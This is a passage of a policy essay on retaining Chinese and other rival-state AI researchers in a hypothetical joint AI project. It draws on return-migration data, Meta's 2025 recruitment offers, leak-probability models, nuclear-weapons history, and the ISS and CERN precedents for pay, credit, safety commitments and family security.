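This is strong evidence that loyalty to the home state doesn't usually override everything else. These researchers lived through the China Initiative, the pandemic and the rise of China's AI industry, and fewer than 2% a year went back. The sample was only 100 people, so the true share who returned over six years could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, which would still be a small minority. But they had all chosen to move to America, so they were probably less attached to China than their classmates who stayed.

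The ten who returned were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Three of the 87 who stayed also founded companies, a much lower rate, but with so few founders the difference could be due to chance.

The Economist's figures make returning to China look far more common. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% were working in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. This does not contradict the other study, because the two measured different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had a place at an American institution in 2019, while The Economist counted a new group of authors each time, including people who went home as soon as they graduated, from any country. The trend may also exaggerate the change in behaviour. The Economist points out that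 Chinese universities reward conference papers with promotion, while many of America's best researchers now work in secretive companies. If researchers in America publish less, returnees will make up a larger share of authors even if nobody else goes home.

The rise is still too large to dismiss, and it fits what the interviewed researchers said about jobs. It suggests that researchers most often return early in their careers, before they have bought a house or won tenure. If so, a project would find researchers cheapest to keep once they had settled, and hardest to keep in the year they graduate.

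*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, June 2026) examined researchers who had contributed to DeepSeek's work. Of those who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States returned, and the length of their stay did not predict who would. This is weak evidence that living in America does little to keep people there, because the study sampled only people who had contributed to a Chinese company's research. It left out Chinese researchers who settled in California and never worked with DeepSeek.

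### Why so few foreigners follow

Chinese-born researchers and foreigners can both apply for much of what China offers, so comparing their responses might show how much ties to China matter. The Hundred Talents Program, started in 1994, provides wages, housing and about $280,000 in research funding, and accepts people of non-Chinese origin. Yet Fang and colleagues note that participants in China's talent programmes are overwhelmingly ethnic Chinese. China has also introduced a visa for scientists and lucrative grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

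The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) defines NeurIPS authors' origin by where they took their first degree. In 2025, 30 Chinese-origin authors worked in the United States for every American-origin author working in China. This ratio is based on where people were working, although IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes it as a ratio of moves.

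The ratio exaggerates the difference in willingness to move, because 57% of the authors were Chinese and only 13% were American. About 34% of all authors worked in the United States, and The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had Chinese first degrees, so Chinese-origin researchers in America were about 12% of all authors. American-origin researchers in China were a thirtieth of that, or 0.4% of all authors, which means that roughly 3% of American-origin researchers worked in China. Some of that 3% were probably Chinese citizens who had gone to college in America. Among Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees, 28% worked in China.

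A gap that wide suggests that something other than money and laboratories draws people to China. It may not be patriotism, because Chinese-born researchers also differ from foreign ones in several other ways.

Language is the simplest advantage. An American could read and write papers in English in Beijing, but would struggle to deal with grant committees, landlords and schools. Politics probably matters too. Even among Chinese respondents, Fang and colleagues found that those worried about the rule of law in China were less willing to return, and foreigners know less about how to stay out of trouble there. A foreigner is also less likely to have family in China or old classmates on hiring committees. Together, these advantages could explain the whole gap even if nobody cared about China's national strength.

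Studying researchers who have only some of these ties would be a better test. Ethnic Chinese scientists from Singapore or Malaysia often speak Mandarin but owe China no national loyalty. If they responded to Chinese grants almost as readily as mainlanders, language would explain much of the gap. If Chinese-born researchers whose parents had also emigrated rarely went back, family would explain much of it. Nobody seems to have made either comparison for AI researchers.

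The visa cannot have affected the figures much, because China introduced it in October 2025 and the papers were for a conference that December. Huxiu also treats it as an open question whether China can attract young foreign stars. Elsewhere, grants do move people. Of 46 researchers whom France has funded under a recent scheme, 41 came from the United States, although Huxiu does not report how many were French.

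At best, the comparison with foreigners measures the combined strength of all these ties. That is enough for deciding how much to pay, but it doesn't show whether a researcher would pass on secrets, because some ties, such as missing a mother's cooking, give no reason to copy files.

### What Chinese employers now pay

Returning to China used to mean a large pay cut, but some recruiters reported in 2026 that Chinese offers now match or beat American ones after tax and living costs. Recruiters earn their fees when people move, so they have an interest in making this claim. It has some support at the senior level, where annual packages for elite specialists in China reach 20m yuan ($2.78m), according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

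Government programmes pay much less. The Economist reports that one, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) along with research grants and help with housing. An engineer who leaves a large American company for such a post probably still takes a pay cut. So returning may now pay better for a senior specialist who joins a Chinese company, but not for a young professor.

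AI specialists in China change jobs much as those in California do, and any loyalty they feel to China does not stop them from taking a better job. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 left the Seed laboratory of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in a year, and about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent.

The United States has meanwhile made it more expensive for foreign graduates to stay. In 2026, according to Huxiu, the Department of Homeland Security set a $100,000 fee for the scheme that lets them work in the country for one to three years. A joint project in the United States might have to pay such a fee for each new graduate, on top of whatever it offered them.

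### The offers Meta made in 2025

The largest known offers to AI researchers came from Meta, which was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100m and that none of his best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers joined Meta over the following weeks. One of them, Lucas Beyer, denied receiving $100m.

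The $250m offer mentioned earlier went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had helped to found a start-up. The New York Times reported that he first turned down about $125m over four years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then met him and roughly doubled the offer, and Deitke accepted. Taken at face value, this puts his reservation payment between about $31m and $62m a year. The true figure may be lower, because he may have refused the first offer to get a better one, and he may also have valued Zuckerberg's attention.

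Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused even more. The Wall Street Journal put the possible value of his package at up to $1.5bn over six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate. For a few months people commonly cited Tulloch as a researcher whom money could not buy. He joined Meta in October 2025, so his first refusal did not show that he would never go. His old company said that he had left for personal reasons, and the terms did not become public. He may have got more money, changed his mind about his start-up, or had some other reason.

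People who refused often cited their employer's mission. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that some of his staff would not even talk to Zuckerberg, and that Meta was trying to buy something that cannot be bought. He had an obvious interest in saying so. His staff also owned shares in a company whose valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025, so many of them could expect to become very rich by staying. The founders and early staff of Thinking Machines who refused also held stakes in their company, which investors had just valued at $12bn. None of these people had to choose between a mission and wealth, so their refusals are much weaker evidence of principle than Fuchs's refusal of $1,000.

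At least two researchers who left OpenAI for Meta went back within about a month. A very large payment can persuade someone to take a job without making them want to stay.

All of these offers came from one American company to people at other American companies, so they did not test loyalty to a home state. The make-up of Meta's laboratory is a closer test. According to The Economist, a leaked list described half of the laboratory's researchers as being from China. Coming from China did not stop them from helping an American company build its most advanced AI. But nobody has reported which of them had offers from China at the time, or how large those offers were.

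### What scientists give up to do research

The economist Scott Stern studied the price of a non-financial motive more systematically, among biologists. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he asked whether they accept lower wages from employers that let them pursue and publish their own work.

Comparing different scientists' salaries does not show whether they would give up pay for freedom, because the best scientists tend to get both. Stern therefore studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Employers that allowed publication offered roughly a quarter less. This difference disappeared when he ignored who had received each offer. Similarly, AI stars may still value freedom even though they have both huge salaries and their choice of projects.

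If AI researchers were like Stern's biologists, someone earning the $1.0m of the earlier examples might give up about $250,000 a year for the freedom to publish. That would be a real preference for something other than money, but a large enough payment could outweigh it. The comparison is loose, because Stern studied a small group of biologists more than twenty years ago, and giving up a quarter of a modest salary is very different from giving up $250,000. But his method would suit AI well, because many researchers hold offers from China and America at the same time. Comparing the offers each person received with the one they accepted would be the best available measure of how much they value working in their home country.

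### What a return reveals about price

Under the earlier pay model, a person's choice to go home or stay shows whether their ties at home are worth more to them than the pay and other benefits they would give up by going, minus what they would earn at home.

Suppose a Chinese researcher earns $1.0m a year in America, values the other benefits of being there at $0.3m, and could earn $0.4m in China. Going home would show that the researcher values ties to China at more than $0.9m a year. If Chinese pay rose to $1.0m, the move would show only that those ties are worth more than $0.3m. At $1.3m it would show nothing, because someone with no ties to China would be as willing to go as to stay. Higher pay in China makes returns more common, but it also makes each return weaker evidence of attachment, let alone patriotism.

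The 87 who stayed, most of the group, valued their ties less than what they would have lost by leaving. An ordinary American career was enough to keep them, without special payments.

These choices were only partly free, and working in China is not evidence of loyalty if a graduate could not get an American visa. The share of Chinese researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, and Carnegie's study attributes the rise both to better jobs at home and to stricter American visa rules.

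A joint project would also most need to recruit people outside the 87, mostly researchers who work in the rival state now. Many of them have never lived anywhere else. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Researchers in the rival state may have stronger ties to it than emigrants do, as the Iranian surveys found for sacred values, and no known offer has shown what it would take to recruit them.

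The model also shows why treating an engineer's return home as betrayal is a mistake. An engineer who leaves Google for a well-paid job at Moonshot, and takes no protected files, has done what Tulloch did when he left his start-up for Meta. Beijing may call the move patriotic and Washington may call it disloyal, even if the engineer only wanted a bigger team and a flat near his parents. The United States has still lost his expertise, and its government may reasonably want to prevent such losses.

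## Which terms of inclusion could reach which motive

An offer that persuades only some researchers can be nearly useless or very effective, depending on how many people a transfer needs. One person can give away a short secret, as Fuchs did. Moving a laboratory's tacit knowledge takes a team, and a project can often stop one from forming even if the most loyal researchers refuse its offer.

### One leak or ten departures

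Suppose a joint project employs 200 researchers, and any one of them could pass on a valuable secret. If each has a chance p of doing so over some period, and they decide independently, the chance that all 200 keep the secret is (1 − p)^200. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^200

If each person's chance, p, is 0.5%, that comes to about 63%. If better terms halve p, the figure falls only to about 39%. To bring the figure down to 3%, the terms would have to cut p to about 0.015%.

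Now suppose a rival can use what the 200 know only if at least ten of them come to work for it, and each has a 5% chance of going. The chance that ten or more go is about 55%. Halving each person's chance cuts this to about 3%, because the project would then lose five people on average and rarely as many as ten. Each person who decides to stay makes it harder for the others to form a team, whereas a leaker can act alone.

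A few people whom no offer can reach also matter less when the transfer needs a team. Suppose that five of 200 researchers will certainly go home, and that the other 195 are each equally likely to go, with ten departures expected in total. The chance of at least ten departures is about 56%, and halving each of the 195's chance of going reduces it to about 11%. With leaks, a similar minority can make payment pointless. If ten committed people each have a 10% chance of leaking and nobody else would leak, the chance of at least one leak is 65% however well the project pays the other 190.

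The 0.5% is invented, but *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates real rates from three exposed scandals. The rates range from about 4 leaks per million people per year, for the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, to 245 per million, for bad forensic work at the FBI. Among 200 people, the chance of at least one leak within ten years would be about 38% at the higher rate and less than 1% at the lower. Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret, which makes the rates too low, but using only secrets that got out pushes them too high. The leakers were also exposing wrongdoing to the public, and no foreign government was recruiting them.

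### When people leave together

These calculations assume, as Grimes's model does, that people decide independently, but colleagues often don't. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI as a group, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Suppose the 200 researchers form 20 groups of ten friends, and each group either leaves together or stays. If each group has a 5% chance of leaving, each person's chance is still 5%, but the chance of losing at least ten people is now 64%. Halving the rate only lowers that to 40%. A close group of friends behaves much like a single leaker, so a project might do best to spend its retention budget on the few people whom others would follow.

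A home state can link the decisions of people who have never met by calling all its citizens back. If there is a 10% chance that it issues this call and they obey, the chance of a team transfer is at least 10%, however content the researchers are.

### Whether a partial effect is worth buying

Payment can be worthwhile without persuading everyone. Ball and Gerber found roughly half the risk among Russian scientists with Western grants as among those without, although in that case loyalty also discouraged transfers. Suppose that a joint project could halve each researcher's risk by paying all 200 of them an extra $0.5m, or $100m in total. This would cut the risk of a transfer that needs ten people by about 52 percentage points, so it would pay for itself if the transfer would cost the project more than about $190m. The risk of a single leak would fall by 24 points, so the secret would have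 to be worth more than about $420m.

A secret about training frontier models could easily be worth that much, so the payment might make sense in either case. But the project would still have a 39% chance of losing the secret, and should plan for that.

### Why the plans for a bomb were not enough

The history of nuclear weapons supports treating leaks and team transfers differently. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi, argues that weapons designers depended heavily on tacit knowledge. Soviet scientists set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs's detailed description, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people for a design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

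Britain had both information and people with experience. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some helped write a manual from memory for copying the bomb. Copying it still took five years. In 1944 British planners expected their atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. None of the Los Alamos veterans knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, and the team filled gaps in the bomb's explosive lenses with adhesive tape. Even twenty experts may be too few if none of them has experience with some part of the work.

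This evidence has limits, some of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Much of the delay came from producing plutonium rather than designing the weapon. Many of the designers they interviewed also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much their experience mattered. A design on paper takes far fewer people. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how an American weapons laboratory in the 1960s chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources.

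AI probably needs smaller teams than the bomb did. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) describes AI skills as often tacit and usually learned at advanced employers. But code can be copied perfectly, and a leading Chinese company already has good engineers who could fill the gaps. If three people were enough, halving each person's chance of leaving would reduce a 55% risk that enough people leave to about 18%, compared with 3% if ten were needed. Payment would still help considerably, but less than the bomb's history suggests.

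### Pay

Pay can reach people who would sell what they know or go home for a better salary. The International Space Station is a good precedent for combining pay with a shared project. In 1993 the United States invited Russia to join the station and agreed to pay it $400m. In return, Russia agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states limit their missile exports. The United States particularly wanted to stop Russia from selling rocket engine technology to India in a deal also worth up to $400m. By 1998 NASA had paid Russia about $800m (Squassoni and Smith, 2005, *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*).

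The money seems to have influenced the companies that received it. In *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, Logsdon and Millar (2001) gathered the views of ten specialists, most of whom thought the project had discouraged unwanted exports. Hardly any of the station's major Russian contractors had been publicly linked to serious violations. One specialist noted that engineers now had regular pay and occasional trips to America. NASA funded the study, though, and companies that attracted Western customers may have been more careful about exports anyway.

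Other Russian organisations kept helping Iran build missiles. In 1999 the chairman of the House Science Committee said that even parts of the Russian space agency were breaking the export rules. This doesn't contradict the contractors' good record, because the agency had 104 facilities and the station's money did not reach them all equally. Similarly, paying a project's own staff well will probably have little effect on people elsewhere in the home state.

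The United States then found it hard to stop paying. In 2000 Congress banned payments for the station unless the president certified that Russia was working to prevent weapons transfers to Iran. No president did, but NASA would soon depend on Russia's Soyuz capsules, first as lifeboats and later as its only way to reach the station, so Congress granted an exemption in 2005. A joint AI project that depended this heavily on a rival's researchers could not credibly threaten to stop their pay either.

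### Computing power and research freedom

Some researchers mainly want to do work they could not do at home. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, could offer them the Large Hadron Collider. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from the Russian research town of Dubna, said that experiments in Russia were possible but less interesting. A summer school run jointly with CERN had inspired him as a student, and he now works in Germany.

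A computing cluster could attract AI researchers in the same way, but only while it is better than what they could use at home. ITER, a fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, shows how a shared facility can lose this advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private companies are on track to overtake it. ITER still offers physicists something unusual despite the delay, but an AI project that fell even one year behind would probably have little to offer a researcher from a leading Chinese company.

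Research freedom has to reach individual researchers, which an agreement between governments doesn't guarantee. One specialist in Logsdon and Millar's study complained that older scientists dominated the Russian space agency's programmes, and wanted NASA to insist on decision-making powers for younger ones. A joint AI project could give each researcher a personal allowance of computing time that no manager from either country could take away. Freedom to publish is harder to grant, because publishing a method makes it available to everyone, including the home state.

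### Authorship and rank

Public credit and senior posts can satisfy a wish for prestige. The space station offered Russian engineers a chance to be seen working with the world's best. One specialist in Logsdon and Millar's study thought professional relationships had done more than money to convince many Russians. Selling missiles to poorer countries might have earned them money, but it would not have shown that they were "capable of competing at the highest level."

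Recognition that depends on politics can turn into a grievance. In 2023 the teams running CERN's experiments stopped naming Russian institutes in their lists of authors. The laboratory later ended its cooperation with those institutes. Rindler-Daller (2025), in *On CERN and Russia*, called that decision an affront to the Russian scientists who had contributed. CERN did keep departing scientists on its publications for a year, as it does for anyone who leaves. A joint AI project could go further and promise permanent credit for finished work, whatever happens between the governments.

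Naming researchers as authors also identifies them to anyone who wants to recruit them. Anyone can look up the 544 contributors to the three Chinese models, and the home state could likewise find a joint project's researchers in its papers. The project could instead give researchers rank within the organisation and publish their names later, but that probably wouldn't satisfy people like A. Q. Khan, who put his name on buildings.

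### A share for the home state

Giving the home state a share of the decisions and results could reach people whose loyalty is too strong for pay. If part of the project's work also serves the home state, a loyal researcher gives up less by staying. Let s be the share of L, the value of serving the home state, that a researcher can get inside the project. The reservation payment then becomes

m + (1 − s)L − b

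With the earlier figures, an s of one half lowers the payment from $1.2m to $0.95m. The researcher who values serving the home state at $50m would need $50.7m without a share, $25.7m with an s of one half, and $1.2m with an s of 99%. This researcher would also have less reason to leak, because the home state would already have most of the results. That might have satisfied Theodore Hall, who feared an American monopoly, more than it would have satisfied Fuchs.

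Russia has kept its place on the space station despite seizing Crimea and invading Ukraine. The economist Stephen Roach, in *From Russia With Love*, credits the station's design, in which Russia supplies the thrusters and the United States the solar power, so neither can run the station alone. Russia had a much weaker position at CERN, where it contributed money and equipment, including detector parts made from more than a million old Soviet navy shell casings, but was only an observer on the governing council. CERN suspended that status within two weeks of the invasion and ended the cooperation in 2024. European governments also had stronger reasons than NASA to punish Russia, so design probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

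An AI project would be hard to make as interdependent as the space station. Anyone with a copy of a trained model and enough chips can run it alone, and Goldstein and Salib's plan would give each government its own copy. A member could also use its share of the results in a secret national programme. One reader objected to Roach that the station was a self-contained project, whereas AI is part of each country's industry and military power. The American and Chinese governments seem to agree so far, since the science agreement they renewed in December 2024 leaves AI out.

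### Safety commitments

People who care mainly about a cause may want proof that the project will not endanger the world. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists commitments that could provide some of that proof, although it concerns a project run by the United States alone. Technical experts on a board would have legal authority to block the training of a new model. Staff could also call an emergency pause, or object through a representative who would keep them anonymous and pursue the dispute until it was decided. Someone who thinks a disaster is coming may regard leaking as a duty, and a procedure that can stop the work gives them an alternative.

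In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this sharing worked because both sides benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety methods can be harder to separate from methods that improve capabilities. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, can make it both safer and more capable.

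Commitments can also fail because of loose wording. Congress's ban on payments to Russia for the space station allowed exceptions to prevent imminent death or serious injury on board, and a House committee later criticised NASA for interpreting "imminent" broadly. A promise to pause an AI project "if risks become serious" would invite the same dispute, but with billions of dollars at stake. Researchers who had joined because of that promise could become the project's angriest critics if managers explained it away.

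### Security for families

A researcher with a secure home for their partner and children has one less reason to leave and is harder to blackmail. Russians based at CERN faced losing that security. According to a copy of a letter that T-invariant obtained, CERN told its Russian users in December 2023 that their agreements would end the following November, and acknowledged that the effect on them and their families could be significant. Those based at the laboratory would lose their visas along with their connection to CERN. A few dozen could not or did not want to go home, some because they had signed statements against the Russian government.

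CERN and its partners helped about 90 scientists find posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay, giving priority to people in danger and people the experiments needed. The effort took more than two years, and a few scientists were still looking when the agreement ended. A joint AI project could give researchers and their immediate families, from the start, the right to live in the host country even if the job or the agreement ends.

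This would not protect parents who stay behind, and many Chinese researchers are only children. The project could pay for the parents' care and for frequent visits, but each visit would put the researcher within the home state's reach. Permanent residence would also make it easier for other employers to recruit the researchers. The home state might see the offer as an invitation to defect and refuse to let its researchers join.

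### Training the people one fears

Including a rival's researchers may teach them what the project hoped to keep from the rival. Alisa Carrigan, who studied how countries acquire nuclear expertise, writes in Physics Today that successful weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one later led the country's atomic energy board. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. The United States and Russia had worried so much about weapons scientists leaving Russia that they did little to monitor who was arriving for training.

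Whether a project should accept this risk depends on whom it hires. Suppose it recruits 100 experienced researchers from a rival's programme and doubles what each can contribute. If 20 go home, the rival gets back the equivalent of 40 researchers, which is still fewer than the 100 it lost. The rival gains only if more than half return. But if the project hires students and makes each of them ten times as useful, the rival gains if more than one in ten returns. Researchers also seem most likely to go home early in their careers, which adds to the risk of hiring students. If the project collapses and everyone goes home, the rival gains in both cases.

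A project could teach its foreign staff less, but they would notice. MacKenzie recounts that the Soviet Union sent two nuclear weapons designers to help China in the 1950s, and that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak." China built the bomb anyway, with some help from shredded documents the designers left behind. A researcher treated this way would have little reason to stay.

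The training can also benefit both sides. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks that greatly advanced the field. If the American government had blocked the laboratory to slow China down, it might have slowed American companies too.

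### When the salary looks like a bribe

In some of the experiments on sacred values, offering people money made them more hostile, so how the project describes its payments matters. Leon Fuerth, who helped design the American offer on the space station, called it a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble." The Wall Street Journal described the same strategy as partly "cash-on-the-barrel payoffs." Russia accepted the money, but some young specialists in Moscow still suspected that America's concern about arms exports was a way to take Russia's customers.

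A joint AI project could avoid some of this suspicion by paying everyone on the same scale from a fund that the home state also pays into. A researcher is harder to accuse of taking a foreign bribe when their own government provides some of the pay. Contracts should describe the money as a salary for research and not mention staying abroad. These measures are untested and would not help with people who object to the work itself.

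### Orders from home

A home state can also order or pressure its citizens to leave or to hand over what they know, regardless of their own wishes. It can cancel passports, threaten relatives or stop people from travelling after a visit. No salary removes these threats. Roach wants the American and Chinese governments to promise not to detain visiting academics or stop them from leaving. This would help, but it would not protect someone already in the country if the government broke its promise.

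Pressure can also come from the project's side, and voting rules can limit it. CERN has a separate agreement with an international institute in Dubna, where several hundred of its Russian collaborators worked. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end the agreement, but it survived because the rules required two-thirds. A joint AI project could require a similar majority to expel a country's researchers, so that the researchers would not have to worry about every election in a member state. The rule would also make it harder to remove a state that was abusing its membership.

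The best protection against a recall is an agreement that the home state wants to keep. But a government that approves its citizens' participation may want to choose who goes, and can choose people who will report back to it. The project should therefore insist on selecting its own staff, though it could not stop the home state from approaching them afterwards.

It can at least limit what a recall would transfer by never letting one country's citizens hold every post in an important team. The British scientists who came back from Los Alamos had worked in most of its divisions but still did not know how to cast plutonium. Researchers who went home with similar gaps would need time to fill them.
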